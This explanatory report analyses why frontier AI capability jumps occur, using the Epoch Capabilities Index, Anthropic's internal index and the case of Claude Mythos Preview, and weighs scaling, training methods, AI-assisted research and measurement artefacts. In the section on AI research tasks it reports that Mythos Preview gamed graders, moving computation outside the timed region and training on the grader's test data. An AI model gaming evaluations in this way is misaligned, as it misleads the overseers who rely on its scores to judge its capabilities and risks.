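# Why capability jumps between successive frontier AI models: scaling, training methods and AI-assisted research

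## How jumps are measured and what goes into a new model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models by training very large neural networks on text, code and images. Each company releases a new flagship model every few months. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a person or a program can grade, such as competition mathematics or repairs to real software. Individual benchmarks enter and fall out of use, but when researchers combine many of them into one measure, the best models' scores rise in a nearly straight line for long stretches.

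Occasionally, a flagship model scores well above the trend. The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, which scored about five months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's earlier models. The tests may exaggerate such a gain. The company may also have trained a larger model, or given it far more practice at solving problems and more time to reason. Its researchers may have found better methods. Earlier AI models may also have been used for part of the research, in which case the next jump could come sooner than the last. These explanations lead to different forecasts and safety rules, and choosing between them requires a way to measure a jump and a list of what goes into a model.

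### Progress that arrives early

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has measured jumps in older technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and expresses each sudden gain as years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and has now jumped to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

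AI Impacts (2019) subtracts the progress expected over the time elapsed, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once, it counts no discontinuity. By the same rule, a company that skips a release and then publishes a much better model may still be on trend. A jump is therefore a gain between two successive flagship models that is well above what the earlier trend predicted for the time elapsed. Its size is the number of months by which the new score came ahead of that trend.

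On Anthropic's internal index, the trend line through its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the previous flagship, rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scores 5.8 points above that line, which puts it 0.43 years (5.8 divided by 13.6), or about five months, ahead of the trend. This figure already excludes the time between the two releases, because the line keeps rising until the day Mythos Preview was released. Some commentators instead quote the total gain, without subtracting that time. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates by eye that the two models differ by about 8 points, a gain that had earlier taken roughly six months. Two months had passed between the models, so on this rougher estimate Mythos Preview is about four months ahead.

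AI Impacts' lower threshold for recording a jump is ten years, so a five-month lead would not qualify. Even the 2007 leap in computer chess that illustrates *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* was only a little over five years. But in frontier AI, five months is longer than the gap between most successive flagship models.

Every such figure depends on which curve the analyst extends. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven breaks of more than ten years if the past trend is extended as a straight line or an exponential, but none if it is extended as a hyperbola, which steepens faster than any exponential. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. AI Impacts therefore marks a break as "robust" only when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was well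 formed and the new point clearly departs from it.

The rate of progress after a jump matters as much as the jump's size. A level shift is a one-time step up, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself. If the trend is 14 points a year, a level shift of 6 points puts the frontier permanently five months ahead. If the pace instead doubles to 28 points a year, the frontier is one year ahead of the old trend after one year and two years ahead after two. Both can happen together, as in 1987, when a new ceramic superconductor brought 140 years of progress in working temperature at once and the record's pace rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. On the day a new model comes out, however, there is only one data point above the trend line, which is consistent with either a level shift or a slope change.

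### The Epoch Capabilities Index

This arithmetic needs a scale on which a point means roughly the same thing in 2023 and in 2026, and no single benchmark provides one. According to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% of a mock version of a hard American mathematics competition. GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 87% of the mock competition and 25% of FrontierMath, whose problems are harder still. GPT-4's GSM8K score was already too close to the maximum to show much of the difference between the two models, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on FrontierMath.

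The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins such tests into one scale. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and intelligence tests. In the two-parameter version, the chance that model *i* solves item *j* is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% when *a*(θ − *b*) is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 27% when it is −1.

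Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this formula to individual questions to build an index of mathematical ability. The ECI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks, because results for single questions are often unavailable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, in which the predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where C is capability, D is difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope reflects how widely the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of equal difficulty separate models very finely, but only within a narrow range of ability. Mixing difficulties covers a wider range but leaves only a few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

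Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C two units above B. C is then four units above A, even though A and C never took the same test. In practice, a computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once by searching for the values that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. They gave the procedure no data on release dates or computing power, so they did not build in the fairly straight line that appears when capability is plotted against time.

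The formula predicts the same scores if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope halved, or if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, so the scale has to be set by convention. Ho and colleagues anchored theirs to WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, which gave GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. One unit in the original paper equals about 24 points on the public index. A score of 150 means nothing by itself, and only differences between models and the relative steepness of trends are informative.

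Even the differences between scores rest on assumptions. Under the S-curve, a rise from 50% to 73% is the same size as a rise from 73% to 88% on every benchmark, and a curve with a different shape would space the models differently. The mix of tests matters too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its weight. Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change without any new test of that model. Estimates near the top of the scale are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5 in Epoch AI's data, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The public frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval amounts to nearly three months of progress in either direction, and a five-month lead is only modestly longer.

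### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic runs its own version, the AECI. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic merged Epoch's public data with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The private tests give the company more evidence about its own models. But few models and few benchmarks appear in both datasets, so the two are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare AECI scores directly with public ones. The 5.8 points above are AECI points, so they can be converted into months of Anthropic's own trend but not compared with a 5.8-point gain on the public index.

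To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each model, drops any model that did not beat its predecessors, and fits a line whose slope changes at one of the remaining models. The slope ratio is the rate after that breakpoint divided by the rate before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it goes from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. Moving the break barely changes the early rate but more than doubles the late one, because only one new model comes after Opus 4.6.

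A one-time level shift can produce a large slope ratio even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. If the earlier trend of 14 points a year continues and a model released two months after its predecessor adds a one-time step of 6 points, the score rises by 8.3 points over those two months. That is a pace of 50 points a year and a slope ratio of 3.6. Measured over a full year from the predecessor's release, the rise is 20 points instead of 14, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio keeps falling toward 1 over longer periods, whereas it would settle at 2 if the pace had doubled.

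Ho and colleagues tested how well a kinked line detects real accelerations when the computer finds the breakpoint. The method detected a built-in doubling of the pace within two to three months in artificial data with moderate noise. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look, which seems reasonable given how often it gives false positives. On the real record up to late 2025, it put a break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95.

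### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress in a more tangible unit. It works out how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes.

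Whether a model looks ahead of trend can depend on the success rate chosen. Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend line at 50% success, though well within the margin of error, and on the line or slightly below it at 80%.

Time horizons grow exponentially, so analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. Measured this way, time horizons closely track the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that a linear relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation. When the ECI was released, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A chart of time horizons that curves upward and an ECI chart that rises in a straight line can therefore show the same progress. Both measures rely on tasks that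 a program can grade, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The inputs

Making a frontier model starts with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages use training compute, the computation that goes into the model the company releases.

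Both also use data, and its quality can matter as much as its quantity. Companies filter what they collect from the web, have older models write new training text, and pay for practice tasks for RL. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era that learned by imitating a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, though BERT had to be trained first.

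Inference compute is the computation a model uses to do work after training. More of it improves the results because the model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before giving an answer. Epoch AI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a generous allowance for it, a gain equal to almost four months of progress at the recent public rate. The same trained model's score on the mock mathematics competition rises from 36% to 78%.

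The remaining inputs are researcher labour and experiment compute. Researchers produce ideas, and laboratories use experiment compute, which is separate from the compute for the final training run, to test which ideas work. Anthropic calls compute "a key ingredient" of research progress, since a promising idea needs large-scale trials before a laboratory relies on it for a flagship model. This research produces compute multipliers, which are improvements in method or data that give the same capability for less training compute.

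Training compute and compute multipliers combine in a simple identity:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{compute multipliers}$$

If a company uses three times as much computation to train its new model, and its researchers have found changes that together cut the computation needed for the same performance to a quarter, effective compute rises twelvefold. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken twelve times the previous model's computation.

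Ho and colleagues describe capability as C = *k* ln F + *b*, where F is training compute and better methods raise *b*. From three families of Meta's open Llama models, they estimate *k* at 0.168 on average. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 9 points on the public index, and a 6-point jump takes about 4.5 times the effective compute. Estimates of *k* for the individual families range from 0.12 to 0.20, so a 6-point jump could take from 3.5 to 8 times the effective compute. The Llama models also predate the heavy use of RL, so 4.5 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

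The identity treats a multiplier as a fixed number, but some improvements help more in larger runs. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer that underlies today's language models improved efficiency by a factor of 6.3 in a small training run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. A company that scales up therefore gains more from methods it already had, and an outsider may mistake these gains for new discoveries. The identity also omits inference compute. In addition, several inputs can change at once. Longer reasoning and heavier RL arrived within the same few months of 2024, as Epoch AI points out, and their effects are hard to separate using the public record.

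The competing explanations of a jump emphasize different inputs. On the measurement view, part of the jump comes from the tests and the measurement scale, so none of the inputs has to change. On the pretraining view, the jump depends on training compute, especially the size of the first stage. On the view that credits RL and longer reasoning, it depends on the second stage, the practice tasks used there, and inference compute.

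Anthropic attributes the jump in Mythos Preview to compute multipliers that human researchers discovered. Those who believe AI-assisted research causes the jumps point to the same multipliers and disagree only about whose labour produced them. Their case depends on researcher uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher does with AI than without it, and on how much experiment compute limits that extra work. The central quantity is AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the faster pace that would disappear if AI had not helped with the research. No capability index can measure it, because a multiplier raises the score equally whether a person or a model found it.

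## Claude Mythos Preview and the explanation its developer gave

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company kept the model off general sale because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to some outside testers and a group of organisations that maintain important software. Nearly all the published evidence about the jump therefore comes from Anthropic, as does the best-known explanation, that human researchers made advances with little help from AI.

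### Benchmark scores

The scores below are percentages. GPT-5.4 is the OpenAI model that Anthropic used for comparison, and a dash means that Anthropic gives no score.

| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 80.8 | 93.9 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer repairs across many files | 53.4 | 77.8 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repairs that involve screenshots | 27.1 | 59.0 | – |
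| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 65.4 | 82.0 | 75.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.3 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| USAMO 2026 | Olympiad mathematics proofs | 42.3 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many fields | 40.0 | 56.8 | 39.8 |
| GraphWalks | Tracing links through very long inputs | 38.7 | 80.0 | 21.4 |
| OSWorld | Operating ordinary desktop software | 72.7 | 79.6 | 75.0 |

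Mythos Preview was much better at coding than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and its rival, GPT-5.4. It failed 6.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems, while Opus 4.6 failed 19.2%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it failed 22.2%, compared with 46.6% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower than Mythos Preview. The small rise on GPQA Diamond means little, because Opus 4.6 had already scored above 91%.

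The biggest rise in the table, 55 points on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, is different because Anthropic was mostly catching up with a competitor at writing proofs. GPT-5.4 already scored 95.2%, so this gain counts towards a jump in Anthropic's own series but barely raises the best score by any model.

Some of these problems come from public sources, so a model may have seen the answers in training. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution was memorised. Anthropic then removed the suspect problems, which made up 8 to 15% of each benchmark at its chosen cut-off. This narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after the model's training data ended, so memorisation can't explain that score. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's own, but the third, Google's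 Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

Mythos Preview also used fewer tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, on at least one test. On BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts on the web, it scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (86.9% against 83.7%) but used about a fifth as many tokens per task (226,000 against 1.11 million). Longer reasoning therefore can't explain the improvement. However, a larger model spends more computation on each token, so the saving in inference compute may be much smaller than the saving in tokens.

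### AI research tasks

Anthropic also tests its models on tasks from AI research and engineering. The thresholds in the last column are Anthropic's estimates of what a skilled person would achieve in the stated number of hours.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (a low-level program) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× in 40 hours |
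| Speeding up language-model training (average) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% in 40 hours |

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on all five tasks, but the size of the gains is hard to interpret. The average speedup in language-model training rose by about half, from 34-fold to 51.9-fold, whereas it had doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. On three of the five tasks, Opus 4.6 had done worse than the older Opus 4.5. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an experimental scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools, it sped up the kernel 427-fold, more than Mythos Preview did with the standard scaffold.

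These tests had also nearly stopped being useful. Anthropic built them to rule out a dangerous capability, reasoning that a model that fails them can't contribute much to AI research. Recent models pass nearly all of them, but passing says little about whether a model can do real research, which is much less tidy. Anthropic has stopped reporting the tasks with a fixed maximum score, which no longer distinguish recent models, and it gave the remaining results no weight in its decision about the model.

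Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the training task, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic threw out those attempts, and people checked every top score by hand.

In a test closer to real research, outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to work out, build and test what Mythos Preview had found. According to Anthropic, the model still judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem also suited AI unusually well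 because it had quick feedback and a clear measure of success. The result is decent evidence that Mythos Preview could do more for research than Opus 4.6, but it isn't evidence of how Anthropic made the model.

### Why the size of the bend is uncertain

On Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points over the earlier trend produces slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it refitted the index after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also rebuilt the index for each earlier release date, using only the scores available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it is first released. If so, the break at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic gives no figures from this second check.

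In its conclusion, the company adds that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and the method. One new model can probably establish no more than an upward bend of uncertain size.

Mythos Preview's score on the index is uncertain partly because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it, and a near-perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability. Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars show how much the score depends on individual tests, but not whether the whole collection is biased, for instance toward the skills that Anthropic works hardest to improve. Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and accepts that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also says that it does not know whether later models will continue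 the steeper trend.

### Total acceleration and the part due to AI

The index measures how fast the company's models are improving, whatever the reason. Anthropic's safety policy deals with a narrower danger, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Hiring more people or buying more chips also speeds up progress, so the policy counts only the acceleration attributable to AI, with a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic kept this distinction when it revised the policy in July 2026.

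A little algebra makes the difference clear. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the earlier rate of progress, *r*<sub>1</sub> the present rate, and *r*<sub>c</sub> the rate that the company would reach today without any help from AI. Then

$$r_1 - r_0 = (r_1 - r_c) + (r_c - r_0)$$

The first bracket is the part of the increase due to AI. The second covers everything else, including extra compute and human discoveries. Suppose the pace has risen from 14 to 28 points a year. If the company would have reached 26 without AI, AI accounts for 2 of the 14 extra points. If it would have reached only 16, AI accounts for 12. The index provides estimates of *r*<sub>0</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub>, but nobody can observe *r*<sub>c</sub>, so any claim about it needs other evidence.

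Anthropic uses total acceleration as a screening test, arguing that if the overall pace of progress has not risen, one can be reasonably sure that AI has not raised it. This holds only if the rate of progress without AI has stayed level. If good ideas are getting harder to find and that rate has dropped from 14 to 10 points a year, AI could be adding 4 points a year while the trend stays straight. In this case the trend did bend, so Anthropic had to argue about the cause.

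### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic concludes that the bend does not reflect AI doubling the pace. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people behind the gains that it could identify, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

The dates fit this account. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Most of the research behind Mythos Preview must have been done before that release, when the researchers had Opus 4.5, its predecessors and perhaps unfinished versions of Opus 4.6.

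Anthropic also argues that the index's slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before that model existed. Any AI that helped was therefore an earlier model, and Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors. That is correct, but it concerns which models helped and gives no reason to think their help was small. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the reasoning "backward", because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, stronger ones should do so even more. Redwood Research regards this as a minor to moderate flaw. It seems more serious for deciding whether a feedback loop has begun, since such a loop would start with help from earlier models.

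Another argument is that making staff more productive does not speed up research progress by the same amount. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute for experiments, and the company estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift.

Finally, Anthropic looked into several claims from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself. Each time, the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the credit became harder to assign once the full sequence of events was known. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up positive claims and would have missed any useful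 idea from a model that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic calls these reasons independent, but only the interviews bear directly on how Mythos Preview came about. The survey and the disputed discoveries concern what people did with the model afterwards. They matter indirectly, because if even Mythos Preview could not double the pace of research, weaker models presumably had not done so before it. Those models could still have increased the pace by 30% or 50%.

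Anthropic bases its wider judgment that Mythos Preview is not close to replacing its researchers mainly on daily work with the model. In one example it gives, Mythos Preview was asked to make a program faster and ran about 160 extra experiments at the end, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. In another, it correctly answered a question about Anthropic's own programming interface, then reversed itself and confidently defended the wrong answer. A single test settled the question, but the user had to ask for it. A model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to run a research programme alone, though it could still write most of the code for one.

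### How an unpublished discovery can cause a step

Anthropic's account works only if human research can produce a sudden gain. It can, because researchers test ideas in small training runs and put the ones that work into the next large run. A single model release can therefore bring users several months of discoveries at once.

Gains from separate improvements also multiply. On the rough conversion from Meta's Llama models, a 6-point rise on the public index takes about 4.5 times the effective compute. Three improvements that each cut the necessary computation by 40%, none of which need be a historic breakthrough, would together multiply effective compute by 4.6 (1 ÷ 0.6, cubed). If the company keeps the methods secret, its rivals stay on their old trend and the jump appears only in its own models.

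A discovery of this kind should produce a level shift, because later models keep the improvement but do not gain it again. A slope change would require discoveries to keep arriving faster than before. The models Anthropic has released are at least compatible with a level shift. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was back within about a point of the old trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone can support this reading, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

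A much larger training run would produce the same jump, though, and Anthropic's description of how it trained Mythos Preview covers data sources and filtering but gives no figure for compute. Anthropic also attributes only "the gains we can identify" to human research, and it does not say how many of the 5.8 points those gains explain. Human discoveries might account for nearly all of the jump or for half of it, with a larger training run accounting for the rest.

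### What the interviews can show

Researchers can usually say who had an idea, roughly when, and whether a model suggested it. If an AI system had proposed the central advance behind Mythos Preview, they would very probably know. The interviews are therefore good evidence against the strongest version of the AI explanation, that a model made the breakthrough itself.

The interviews are much weaker evidence about ordinary help from AI. Suppose a researcher has an idea unaided, and AI-written code lets the team test it in ten months instead of twelve. In an interview, the researcher would truthfully describe a human discovery. Yet without AI the model would have arrived two months later, so AI would account for two months of a five-month lead. To detect this, the interviewer would have to ask how long the work would have taken without AI, which people are bad at estimating. METR (2026) had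 already raised both problems when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. It said that calibrated answers are hard to get from staff, and it criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic does not say how many people it interviewed, what it asked them, or how much help would have counted as significant. It also had a stake in the result, since a different answer could have meant that the model had crossed a threshold in its safety policy. None of this suggests that the interviews were misleading, but readers have to trust the company's summary.

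Anthropic describes the interviews as its most direct evidence and also as the part it can least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance are "research-sensitive". It has an obvious commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals could copy a method worth several months of progress. Anthropic says it gave external reviewers more detail, but the part of the system card it refers readers to describes tests of the model's abilities and contains no outside verdict on what caused the jump. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) does not provide one either. It reviews the earlier risk report, and a footnote states that it does not apply to Mythos Preview.

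From August to October, an outside team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the research behind Mythos Preview probably dates from then, so METR's estimate for that period somewhat supports Anthropic's April account.

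Most of the underlying evidence is still secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. Publishing everything in April might therefore have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it.

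Anthropic's position has changed since April. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, while a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These statements are about research done with Mythos Preview and its successors, so they don't show who made the discoveries behind Mythos Preview itself. They do cast doubt on one of the supporting arguments. In April, Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift its staff were reporting, but within about four months its central estimate was already close to a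 doubling. Unless the uplift grew enormously over the summer, the April calculation understated how much AI help contributes to progress.

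## The view that measurement makes the jumps look larger

On the measurement view, AI improves at a fairly steady pace, and the way people test and release models makes some of that improvement look like leaps. This view holds that there was little or no unusual advance behind Mythos Preview, whereas people arguing over who made the advances assume there was one to explain.

### Equal gains in ability, unequal gains in score

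On a single benchmark, scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and each of five successive models is 2 units more able than the last. If the first model is 4 units below the benchmark's difficulty, the five models score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The scores rise slowly, jump by 38 points twice and then level off, even though ability increases by the same amount each time.

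Researchers tend to publish a new benchmark while the best models still do badly on it, so the next few models climb the steep part of the curve. How steep it is depends on the tasks. With a slope of 0.5, the two leaps shrink to 23 points each. The curve seems to be steep for METR's software tasks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in just a few years.

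Turning the curve around converts a score *P* back into ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\theta - b = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

This correction can enlarge a gain as well as shrink it. Mythos Preview raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 53.4% to 77.8% and on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 93.9%. In percentage points, the gain on Pro is almost twice as large. After the correction, if both tests have a slope of 1, the gain is 1.1 units on Pro and 1.3 on Verified.

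The S-curve can therefore explain a leap on one benchmark, but it does not explain the jump on Anthropic's index well, because the index already corrects for it. The assumed curve or the mix of tests could still distort the index. If most of the new hard benchmarks test coding, a model that is unusually good at coding will also rise on the general scale.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about what happens when models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one example, arithmetic, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on short sums, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable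 numbers in a neural network.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused most of the suddenness. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 6%. At 70% per digit it scores 24%, and at 90% it scores 66%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced apparent emergence in simple image models by choosing a strict enough rule. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that scoring made the jumps look sudden, but they did not think it explained everything.

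Later work partly supported both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Schaeffer returned to the subject with a larger group in 2024 and found that scores can be hard to forecast even when the underlying progress is smooth. On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the specific wrong answers listed, and it is hard to predict how this changes with model size.

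Strict scoring explains many sudden gains, though probably not all. This explanation applies only partly to a jump like the one in April 2026. Emergence concerns single tasks, and an average over hundreds of benchmarks smooths out thresholds that different tasks reach at different times. For the whole average to jump, a model would have to cross many thresholds at once, which would itself need explaining.

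### How small errors add up on long tasks

Long tasks are all-or-nothing tests of many steps. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the work, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.5% reliability the length rises to about 138 steps. A gain of half a percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore doubles the length of work the model can do. On a task of 500 steps, a model with 99% reliability succeeds only 0.7% of the time. Halving its error rate once raises the success rate to 8%, halving it again raises it to 29%, and a third halving raises it to 54%.

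Developers and their customers may well experience this as a leap, since the new model succeeds more often than not at a task that no earlier model could finish. But the mechanism doesn't put a model above the usual exponential trend. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, so a model rises above the trend only if its error rate has fallen faster than usual.

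The assumption that errors are random is also too simple. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and gives mixed results on the rest. If errors were random, most of these tasks would give mixed results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas a statistical model that treated attempts as independent predicted about 60%. Models seem to fail largely because there are particular things they can't do. A new model that learns one of these things can begin to pass a whole group of tasks at once, which is a real gain in ability rather than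 an artefact of measurement.

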